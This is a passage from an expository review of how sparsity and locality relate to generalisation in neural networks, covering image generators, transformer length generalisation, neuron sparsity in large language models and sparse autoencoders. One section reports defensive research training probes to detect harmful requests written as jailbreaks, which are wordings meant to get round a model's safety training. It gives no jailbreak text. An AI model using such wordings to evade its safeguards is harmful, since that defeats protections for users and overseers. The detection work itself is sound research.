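Adding locality fixed both failures, but the full-grid model reached seven objects with an ordinary architecture that didn't impose locality. To test whether that model had learned to be local, Bradley asked each model for four objects, removed one label at a time and measured how much the output changed at each labelled location. The results can be summarised by the share of the total change that occurs at the removed label's location. This share is 1 if each label affects only its own location and 0.25 if each affects all four equally.

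In the noisy early steps, which determine where objects go, labels acted locally in the full-grid model but not in the single-label or list models. In the list model, distant pixels also influenced one another. Across a wider set of models, and at different stages of training, those whose labels acted more locally tended to generalise to more objects.

The three models had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, so the label format must have determined whether training led to a local solution. A local rule may be harder to learn from the list because any slot can refer to any place, whereas each entry in the full grid always refers to the same place. The single-label model had a further handicap because it never received more than one label at a time in training.

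Labelling every object on the grid raised the limit from two objects to seven without any change to the architecture, so enforcing locality was not the only possible remedy. More varied training images alone helped the failing models much less. After training on up to five objects, the single-label model reached only three and the list model six.

### Generalising without locality in the pixels

A model that draws objects by colour is the closest Bradley's experiments come to a counterexample. A red object can appear anywhere, so the label "red" can't control a fixed region of the image. Yet a model trained on one to five coloured objects generalised to seven, although one trained on one to three reached only four. The standard for success was looser, since only a quarter of the images had to contain the full number. Bradley counted the objects by hand in 64 images per setting.

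This result suggests that generalising to more objects doesn't require locality in the pixels, but sparse dependence may still be necessary. The equivalence also holds after an invertible transformation of the image into features, so each colour label could control its own set of features. We can't tell from the object counts whether the model learned such features.

Bradley also examined SDXL, a text-to-image model, using a prompt that asked for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially when little noise remained. But removing a word from the prompt changed different parts of the image by nearly the same amount, so the words did not act locally. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places, which fits the theory.

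The evidence from SDXL's hidden layers is weaker. If two concepts control separate features, the changes they cause in hidden activity should be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The average cosines were between 0.27 and 0.33 for concepts from different categories, such as an animal and a style of painting, and between 0.41 and 0.47 for concepts from the same category, so the categories are only partly separate. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 in the hidden layers and 1.42 in the finished pixels, so the hidden layers separated the categories at most slightly better. Cosines also stay the same under rotation, so even a value of 0 wouldn't mean that each concept had its own units.

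Outsiders don't know exactly which combinations were in SDXL's training data, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. A search of the captions found nothing like a cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model produced some plausible pictures of one. Its hidden layers showed a similar partial separation. The model succeeded with a new combination, but no one intervened on its features to check whether the separation caused that success.

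### Long sequences with few relevant tokens

For language models, the corresponding problem is a text longer than any in training. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied when a transformer that predicts the next token can handle this. Their theory covers tasks with *k-sparse planted correlations*. To generate an example of any length:

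1. Choose k positions in the sequence.
2. Fill them with k related tokens, drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the length.
3. Fill every other position with independent background tokens.
4. Compute the correct answer from the k related tokens alone, using the same rule for every length.

One such task is *k-gram retrieval*, in which the last k tokens also occur earlier in the sequence, and the answer is whatever followed them there. For k = 2, the sequence might be

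q f a c m r t f a

The sequence ends in "f a", and the earlier "f a" was followed by "c", so the answer is "c". The answer depends on only five tokens, the two copies of "f a" and the "c". In general, if the repeated string has k tokens, the answer depends on 2k + 1 tokens, whether the sequence has nine tokens or 9,000.

The theorem concerns a simplified transformer that applies attention to groups of k tokens instead of single tokens. It computes an output for each group and returns the weighted average of these outputs. Besides sparse dependence, the main condition is locality, which means that the model may give weight only to groups that span at most a fixed number of positions. The training sequences must be at least four times as long as this maximum span. The weights must also depend on relative rather than absolute positions, and the relevant groups must be reasonably well spread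 over the sequence.

Suppose the model that best fits sequences of up to L tokens is tested on sequences of M tokens. If the relevant group is equally likely to occur anywhere, the test error is at most proportional to

L² × M³ × δ

where δ is the error of the best model of this type. If some model makes no errors at any length, the learned model makes none at the new length either. With L = 50 and M = 500, however, the factor in front of δ is about 310 billion, so the guarantee is useful only when a nearly perfect model exists.

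The proof relies on locality, which ensures that a block of extra background tokens creates new groups only within itself and with the block next to it. A model that is accurate at several training lengths must give nearly the same answer when such a block is added. Later blocks create the same kinds of group, so each also has only a small effect, and the total effect is at most the sum of these small effects.

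Without locality, a model can fit all the training data and still fail on longer inputs. Golowich and colleagues construct an example in which every token is 1 except for two 2s, and the correct answer is always 1. A good model gives weight only to the pair of 2s, while a bad model also gives weight to every pair of tokens at least L positions apart, and those pairs contribute 0. No training sequence is long enough to contain such a pair, so both models are perfect in training. If L = 10 and a test sequence has 20 tokens, 55 pairs are that far apart. When the 2s are next to each other, the bad model averages one 1 with 55 0s and outputs 1/56 instead of 1.

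This shows that the theorem needs its locality condition, not that every non-local model fails. The good model in the example would also work if the two 2s were far apart.

### Giving related digits the same position

Locality is an unrealistic condition for many tasks because the relevant tokens can be far apart. In k-gram retrieval, the earlier copy of the k-gram may be thousands of tokens away, and the units digits of two 200-digit numbers are about 200 tokens apart. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by changing the numbers that mark each token's position in a transformer's input, so that digits with the same place value get the same position number. In 653 + 049 = 702, where a zero has been added to make the lengths match, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 share one position number, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 share another, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and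 7 share a third.

| Position number | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First number | | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second number | | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Sum | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The transformer writes the sum starting with the units digit. To find the tens digit, it needs the 5 and 4 at position 7 and the carry from position 8. It can work out the carry from the 3 and 9 at position 8 and the 2 it has just written. Each digit of the sum therefore depends on at most five earlier digits, whose position numbers differ by at most one, however long the numbers are.

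Cho and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 30 digits. The median model then got more than 95% of 200-digit sums entirely right. Models trained on numbers of up to ten digits could add 70-digit numbers. Transformers with no position numbers, or with consecutive position numbers starting at a random value, did not generalise well to longer sums. The results are somewhat optimistic because Cho and colleagues used performance on 200-digit sums to choose which version of each model to keep.

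Six-layer transformers did slightly worse than shallower ones, although they can represent the same solution. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models learned shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

Golowich and colleagues proved that, with a simplified form of position coupling, the relevant tokens have to be close together only in the new numbering, not in the sequence. The number of relevant tokens still cannot grow with the length of the sequence, so sparse dependence remains a condition. The designer must also know which tokens belong together, much as Mason and colleagues had to know which corruptions to build modules for.

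### Varying the number of relevant tokens

Golowich and colleagues then tested how much sparse dependence matters by varying k in real transformers. In one task, k of the many bits in a sequence are preceded by a special marker, and the network must say whether the number of 1s among the marked bits is odd. The training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens and the test sequences up to 500. During training, they left random gaps in the position numbers, which exposed the network to large distances.

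Networks trained with at most eight marked bits were almost perfect at 500 tokens, as long as the test had no more marked bits than training did. With more marked bits than in training, accuracy fell quickly even at the training lengths. Networks trained with up to ten or twelve marked bits were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but did worse on long sequences as the number of marked bits increased. Golowich and colleagues trained only one network for each setting, so the exact limit may be partly due to chance.

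Another experiment varied k while keeping the question the same. The network had to decide whether a string of bits contained an odd number of 1s, and it wrote an intermediate answer after every k bits, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the correct answers are 1 1 0 1 1 0 when k is 1, and 1 1 0 when k is 2. Each answer depends on k + 1 tokens, which are the previous answer and the next k bits. All versions with k from 1 to 4 were almost perfect at the training lengths, but those with smaller k did better on longer strings. They did better despite writing more intermediate answers, which gave them more chances to make a mistake, so this is fairly strong evidence that sparse dependence helps.

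The final answer in this task depends on every bit, so only the individual steps have sparse dependence. Golowich and colleagues found a similar benefit in a task of following a chain of assignments, such as a ← b and b ← c, to its end. Transformers handled sequences up to three times as long as in training when they used intermediate steps and a version of position coupling in which the network predicts the position numbers itself. Removing either the coupling or the intermediate steps made them much worse. But writing down intermediate steps also gives a network more computation per problem, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse dependence.

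Length generalisation does not in principle require sparse dependence, even if sparse dependence makes many tasks easier to learn. For example, an attention head that gives every token the same weight computes an average over the whole sequence. It can therefore compute what fraction of the tokens are the letter "a" at any sequence length, although the answer depends on every token.

We don't know the correct rule for ordinary text, so Golowich and colleagues could only measure which tokens a trained model used. They trained a language model on passages of 64 tokens, again with gaps in the position numbers for part of the training, and tested it on passages of 128. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.59 with 64 tokens of context to 14.74 with 128, so the model made good use of the extra text. A model trained on passages of 128 tokens reached 14.49.

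For each prediction, Golowich and colleagues then kept the most recent 64 tokens and only the five earlier ones whose individual removal most reduced the probability of the correct next token. These five provided nearly all the benefit of the earlier text. Because the selection used the correct answer, it may understate how many tokens are needed. The model trained on 128 tokens showed the same pattern, so they suggest that the sparsity may be a property of the text more than of a particular model. Their theory predicts this pattern for a model that generalises to longer text, but they did not vary the sparsity of the text to see whether generalisation would suffer.

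## Sparsity inside large trained models

A language model that relies on only a few distant tokens, like the one Golowich and colleagues trained, may still have most of its units active. Several groups measured sparsity inside large language models in 2025 and 2026. The most direct evidence suggests that a model's representations are sparser where it performs worse, the opposite of what one might expect if sparse representations help networks cope with unfamiliar input.

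### Sparser final layers on harder questions

Jin and colleagues measured the last hidden state, which is the list of activities at the final layer and final token, just before the model predicts what comes next. They studied Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and made questions harder in four ways:

- *Harder maths.* MATH-500 contains 500 problems, graded from level 1 (basic arithmetic) to level 5 (competition problems).
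- *More answer options.* They expanded multiple-choice questions from ten options to 15 and then 20 by adding altered versions of existing wrong answers.
- *Misleading text.* The prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by stating that an equation shows the equality of nine expressions.
- *Longer background.* The question stayed the same while the text before it grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

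In all four cases, the last hidden state was sparser on average when the task was harder. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the absolute correlation between difficulty level and sparsity was above 0.89 on each of three measures.

That figure appears to describe averages over the five levels, and the trend is much weaker for individual problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger set of maths problems with finer difficulty scores, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.27 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 3 billion. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 7% and 2% of the variation between problems. The trend also appears only at the end of the network, and at layer 8 of the smaller model the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09).

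Sparser hidden states were associated with more wrong answers. On MATH-500, the correlation between top-10% energy, a measure of sparsity, and accuracy was −0.915. Harder problems could independently produce both sparsity and errors, so this doesn't show that sparsity causes errors. Finding out would require changing the sparsity while keeping the question the same, which Jin and colleagues did not do. They suggest, without testing it, that training models to have this kind of sparsity could make them more robust, but their accuracy figures give no reason to expect this.

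Difficulty is also an imperfect substitute for distribution shift, since a hard maths problem may resemble the training text as closely as an easy one. In another test, which comes closer to varying only unfamiliarity, they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after different opening texts.

| Text before the question | Example | Top-5% energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
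| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.572 |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.582 |
| False statement | On the inside, bananas are green. | 0.598 |
| Random word | Promotion | 0.760 |

Beginning the prompt with a random word made the hidden state much sparser. This is an odd way to begin a text, but it doesn't make the question require more reasoning. So in these experiments, sparsity seems to be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, not that the model handles it well. The prompt with the random word was also shorter than the others, which could explain part of the difference in sparsity.

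### What a rotation would do to the trend

All these measures depend on the choice of axes, but an experimenter could rotate the models' hidden states without changing any answer, as Ashkboos and colleagues did with LLaMA-2. After a random rotation, a hidden state's coordinates look much like random draws from a bell curve, and the largest 5% of a long list of such draws hold about 28% of the energy.

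The values of 0.57 and 0.76 in the table would therefore both fall to about 0.28, almost eliminating the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. So the model's answers can't depend on this sparsity, but the trend may still reflect something that does affect them, such as how much of the hidden state lies along a few particular directions.

### How familiar inputs might acquire dense codes

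To find the source of the trend, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Q12 P5 Q40", and the model has to predict the second entity. Some facts follow from others by rules. For example, if P1 links x to y and P2 links y to z, then P3 links x to z. They tested the models on facts from the training set and on new facts that follow from those by the rules.

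In the largest network, with 1.34 billion weights, top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to about 0.32 over the first 1,300 training steps, while accuracy rose from around 10% to over 60%. Top-5% energy then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed at around 75%. Jin and colleagues explain this by proposing that the network first selects a few useful units and later spreads the information over more of them. On this account, a dense code results from having learned something well, and inputs unlike the training data stay sparser because they go through less of this spreading.

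Halfway through training, after 2,500 steps, the network gave these results:

| Test facts | Accuracy | Top-5% energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | 81% | 29.6% |
| New, deducible by rules of three or more steps | 63% | 29.8% |
| New, deducible by rules of one or two steps | 38% | 30.1% |

The order matches the explanation, but the whole range is half a percentage point, and smaller networks showed no consistent order. The bottom row also isn't clearly the largest shift. Short rules gave lower accuracy because they often allow several correct answers to the same query, so a network could learn the rule perfectly and still not give the expected answer. The dense state at the end of training is unremarkable, because random numbers would give about the same value of 0.278.

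Jin and colleagues support their explanation with a proof about a simplified network, but the proof doesn't match the experiment well. In the proof, the early increase in sparsity comes from weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks weights, but they trained these networks without it. The proof is also about the average size of the activities, which can fall without the code becoming more concentrated. If two activities shrink from (4, 2) to (2, 1), their average halves, but the larger one still holds 80% of the energy.

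The sparsity of the last hidden state carries some usable information about a problem's difficulty. When Jin and colleagues used it to choose worked examples of similar difficulty for the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, seven more than with the best alternative they tried (75.2%).

### Neurons with one main job

The internal units of each transformer block, usually called neurons, are a more natural place to look for a localised code than the hidden state, because rotating the neurons would change what the model computes.

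Researchers long regarded these neurons as unreadable because many respond to apparently unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the network interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they had misread the evidence. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He acknowledges that the figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what qualifies as one job.

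In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activities in the selected experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.

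These results are good evidence of sparse activation, at least in the sense that most activity at any moment has little effect on the output. They are weaker evidence of a localised code. Even if each neuron has only one function, many neurons may share that function, just as a code can score well on disentanglement and badly on completeness.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, text about the Gospel writer John and text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron's contribution is the same in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented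 concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read the code even though each fact was distributed over many neurons.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model at full capacity is likely to use superposition in the hidden state, where the need to compress information is greater. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference.

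### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 320 neurons comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group worked out how many neurons each model had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

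| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models are sparser in that a smaller share of their units is active, but the number of active units is higher, which makes it harder to understand a prediction by reading every neuron involved. Part of the increase in number may come from the test itself. Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount for them and harder to stay within.

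The reply from inneratom-ai raises two other doubts about the original figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the proportion of neurons that stay active from 7.8% to about 18%. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same limit.

Expert neurons may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

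These measurements show how much the average loss rises when weak activities are removed, but they don't test OOD generalisation. An average can hide large effects on rare inputs. For example, if unfamiliar text made up 1% of the test tokens and had the same loss as the rest, and removing the weak activities doubled the loss on that text, the average would rise by only about 1%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire with the related point that one of the original reasons for studying the inside of language models was that they can behave unexpectedly in domains outside their training data.

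The trend with model size is also weak evidence that generalisation depends on sparsity. Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons and often generalise better, but they also differ from smaller ones in depth, width and usually training. Their activation could be sparser because they have more specialised neurons than are relevant to any one token.

### Reading sparse features from a dense hidden state

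Sparsity might still help a readout of the hidden state handle new kinds of input. If the hidden state stores features in superposition, a linear readout can fail on new combinations of those features even when the hidden state contains all the necessary information.

Suppose a hidden state with two units, u and v, stores three features with strengths a, b and c between 0 and 1. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so

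u = a − c and v = b − c

At most two features are active at once, and the readout must decide whether a is greater than ½. In training, a and c are each active only with b. Whenever a and b are active, u equals a, and whenever b and c are active, u is zero or negative. The readout "u is greater than ½" is therefore always correct in training, and given enough examples, it is the only linear readout that is.

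On a new combination with a = 1 and c = 0.8, the hidden state is (0.2, −0.8), so the readout's estimate of a is low, although a is at full strength. Even training on every combination wouldn't produce a perfect linear readout. The states (0.6, 1) and (−0.4, −1) both have a = 0.6. Any weighted sum that exceeds a threshold at both states also exceeds it at their midpoint, (0.1, 0), where a is only 0.1.

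Sparse decoding gets the new combination right, even though a and c never occurred together in training, because it finds the simplest set of features that could have produced the hidden state. The strengths must satisfy a − c = 0.2 and b − c = −0.8, so a = b + 1 and c = b + 0.8. Since strengths can't be negative, their total is lowest when b = 0, which gives the true values, a = 1 and c = 0.8.

The saving can be large in models of realistic size. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million features of which 100 are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, nonlinear decoding needs about

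k ln(d/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

units, where d is the number of features and k the number active. Linear decoding needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 units in the hidden state, which is enough for nonlinear decoding but not for linear decoding. The number of active features matters most, because the requirement grows only logarithmically with d.

### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

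The usual tool for finding such features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that an experimenter trains on a finished model's hidden states. Like Olshausen and Field's model of vision, it rebuilds each input x from a few entries in a learned dictionary. In the form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe, it computes

z = g(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + e

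where z is the list of feature strengths, g is a function such as ReLU, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b and e are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the active strengths. Some versions instead keep only the k largest strengths, and these are called TopK autoencoders.

The encoder, g(Wx + b), is fast because it computes every strength in a single step, but one step may not be enough. In the example with two units, the correct value of a is u when the other active feature is b, and u − v when it is c. One ReLU applied to one weighted sum can't equal both. An encoder that is exact on the training combinations will output u, so it will give 0.2 for the new combination, the same mistake the linear readout makes.

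Classical sparse coding avoids the learned encoder and solves a new problem for each input. A standard method, FISTA, works roughly as follows:

1. Set all feature strengths to zero.
2. Compare the hidden state with the one that the current strengths would produce, and adjust the strengths to reduce the difference.
3. Move every strength slightly towards zero, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.
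4. Repeat the previous two steps until the strengths stop changing.

This takes much more computation (100 repetitions in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations) and needs a correct dictionary, but it doesn't depend on which features occurred together in training.

Autoencoders can also miss features whose geometry doesn't match the encoder's assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU encoder assumes a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while a TopK encoder assumes every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Real models violate both assumptions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. A feature's absence from an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

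### Sparse decoding on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial hidden states whose true features they knew. As in the example, the task was to decide whether one feature had a strength above ½. In training, that feature occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in the OOD test only with features from the other half. They decoded the hidden states in several ways and trained the same kind of linear readout on each result.

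Sparse decoding with the true dictionary reached an OOD accuracy of about 0.97 at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by classical methods, it reached 0.92 for up to 500 features, while a linear readout of the raw hidden state reached 0.83. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 units, the learned dictionary gave 0.88 and the linear readout 0.68. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear readout in that setting, however much training data they had. With thousands of features, the classical method also failed to learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the linear readout.

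This is direct evidence that finding a sparse code can help a readout handle new combinations. It supports a narrow version of the claim, because the hidden states were designed to be sparse mixtures of features. Nearly all their units were active at once, so the method requires sparse features but not sparse unit activity.

### Encoder or dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain why autoencoders fail differently in two published versions of this work. In the conference abstract, they blame the learned encoder, stating that its errors outweigh all others and that decoding each input separately helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's own dictionary. In an updated version of the full paper, they blame the dictionary and report that changing only the decoding method "does not close the gap".

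The updated version has the more relevant experiment, which kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The score was the average correlation between the recovered and the true features, where 1 means perfect recovery up to scale. It stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either the original encoder or FISTA, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 in the same comparison. The directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries were wrong, so a better encoder couldn't help much.

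The TopK autoencoder is an exception that may partly reconcile the two accounts. Its dictionary was much better than the others and gave a score of about 0.87 on new combinations. With a dictionary that good, replacing the encoder could make a real difference, as the proceedings abstract describes. But the swaps suggest that the dictionary is the main obstacle for most autoencoders. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested Pythia and Gemma 2 only in distribution.

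### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared sparse and dense readouts of a language model in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training, and the OOD test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

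The team expected sparsity to help, because a probe that uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training requests than one that uses the whole hidden state. This is the same reasoning as in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, with learned features in place of raw inputs. But the sparse probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. Because of this and related work, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

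So a readout didn't need sparse features to handle this shift. The comparison is less informative about whether good sparse features would help. The team found that apparently clear features often failed to activate when they should have, so a probe that relies on a few of them will miss some harmful requests. Dense probes were also so accurate that there was little room for improvement.

Other comparisons were also discouraging for autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without autoencoders gave similar results on several tasks, including identifying accidental correlations in a dataset. Their follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that such results count against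 autoencoders, not sparse decoding in general. Their simulations support that distinction, but nobody has shown that a better dictionary would beat a dense probe on a real model under distribution shift.

Using a model's own neurons requires no dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

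## Designing an experiment that separates needed from convenient

When a sparse readout loses to a dense one, the cause may just be poor features, and a sparse network that beats a dense one may just have trained better. Most comparisons so far don't rule out such explanations. A series of controlled comparisons can rule them out one at a time, provided the experimenter decides beforehand which results would mean that sparsity is needed and which would mean that it only helps.

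### The procedure

1. Write down the property and how to measure it, the shift, the learner, and the budget of data and compute. An experimenter who leaves these open can later pick the combination that gives the hoped-for result. The usual sign is a conclusion that reverses under another reasonable measure, such as the Gini index instead of Hoyer sparsity.
2. Match the models on in-distribution accuracy, number of weights and training compute. Otherwise the sparse model may do better on unfamiliar inputs only because it does better on all inputs. If so, its advantage disappears among models that are equally accurate on familiar data.
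3. Add the bias to a learner that lacks it and fails. It is easy to add something else by accident, often information about the task. Mittal and colleagues guarded against this by changing one thing per model, and Bradley by enlarging the patches again to see whether the failure returned. If a sham version of the change helps just as much, the bias was not responsible.
4. Suppress the property in a learner that acquired it unaided and generalises. The network may keep the property in a form that the measure misses, for example by rotating a localised code. In that case, a search over weighted sums of units will still find it.
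5. Vary the strength of the bias. An on-off comparison can miss the best value. In Aaronson and colleagues' income test, for example, the most accurate models in Texas were neither the sparsest nor the densest. When experimenters test only one strength each, their studies can contradict one another for no deeper reason.
6. Try a constraint that is equally tight but not sparse. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights in which only 1% may differ from zero has 10,000 adjustable numbers. So does the product of a 1,000 by 5 matrix and a 5 by 1,000 matrix, which has low rank but usually no zeros. If both generalise equally well, the benefit probably came from having less freedom.
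7. Repeat everything with more varied data and larger models. A single budget can make a saving look like a necessity, and the mistake becomes visible when the gap closes as the budget grows.

### Turning class selectivity up and down

An experiment on image classifiers from 2020 is a good model for suppressing a property and varying its strength. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of picture:

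selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

A unit's selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average activity for all the others. A unit with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The training loss is the usual loss minus α times the network's average selectivity, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them.

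Earlier studies mostly removed selective units from trained networks. Removing a unit shows how much the network relies on it, but not whether the network had to develop it. A unit can also look unimportant when removed because another unit duplicates it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, ordinary networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its ordinary level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

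They also checked whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units. For each network, they looked for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity, and this maximum fell too. They also tested whether networks trained to have unusually high selectivity had become less accurate because most of their units were inactive. But in networks that had already lost accuracy, most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs.

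These accuracies are all in-distribution. A follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), tested such networks on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Discouraging selectivity raised average accuracy on the corrupted pictures from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. The results were similar after controlling for differences in accuracy on clean pictures. But selectivity helped against adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to mislead a particular network. Because selectivity can have opposite effects on different kinds of altered picture, experimenters have to choose the shift first.

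For ordinary corruptions, image classifiers did not need units devoted to single classes, and did better with fewer of them. This is evidence against only one kind of localised code. A unit that responds only to fur would be active for many animals, so it would have low class selectivity even though it represents a single variable.

### Learning the bias from the task

Another approach is to let the task determine the best bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the tendency of ReLU networks to learn functions that change gradually as the input changes, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* People have credited this tendency, as they have sparsity, with making networks generalise.

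Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network's weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to lower the error on separate validation data. Each round of the outer loop began with new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would suit the task and not one particular network. They measured a trained network's complexity by moving in small steps from one training input to another and adding up the absolute changes in the network's output.

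The answer depended on the task:

| Task | Result with learned curves |
| --- | --- |
| Naming the class of a picture | Little or no gain over ReLU |
| Predicting the class number as a quantity, from the same pictures | Clear gain, with more complex functions |
| 16 sets of tabular data | Closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees |
| Modular addition | Reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner |

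For classification, an activation function that started as ReLU became very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. An experimenter who tested only this task might have concluded that networks need the simplicity bias in general. On the tabular data, networks performed best when each input feature had its own activation function. These networks had sharp decision boundaries along the axes, as decision trees do, so a bias tied to the axes seems to suit such data.

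In one test of distribution shift, each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network use them much more. But with longer training the network returned to relying mainly on the digits, so the result depends on training length as well as inductive bias.

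The outer loop for this test used validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the curve was shaped by information about the shift that the ReLU network never received. The test can still show that a different bias can change which feature a network uses. It can't fairly show that one bias generalises better than another, because the training pictures alone don't determine which part is right to use.

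### A bottleneck described as necessary

Rajpal and Goodman (2026) claim in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* that a compression bottleneck is "necessary" for generalisation in one prediction task. Their inputs come from systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution never settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle. They used a random rotation to map the three variables into a ten-dimensional space, added noise, and asked a network to predict the next ten values. They trained the network on three systems under many rotations and tested it on new rotations and three new systems.

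The network has a *reservoir* of 500 recurrent units whose random weights never change. A trained linear layer, the bottleneck, reduces their activities to a few numbers, and a linear readout fitted by ridge regression turns those numbers into the prediction. The network generalised to new rotations and new systems with the bottleneck, but only fitted the training data without it.

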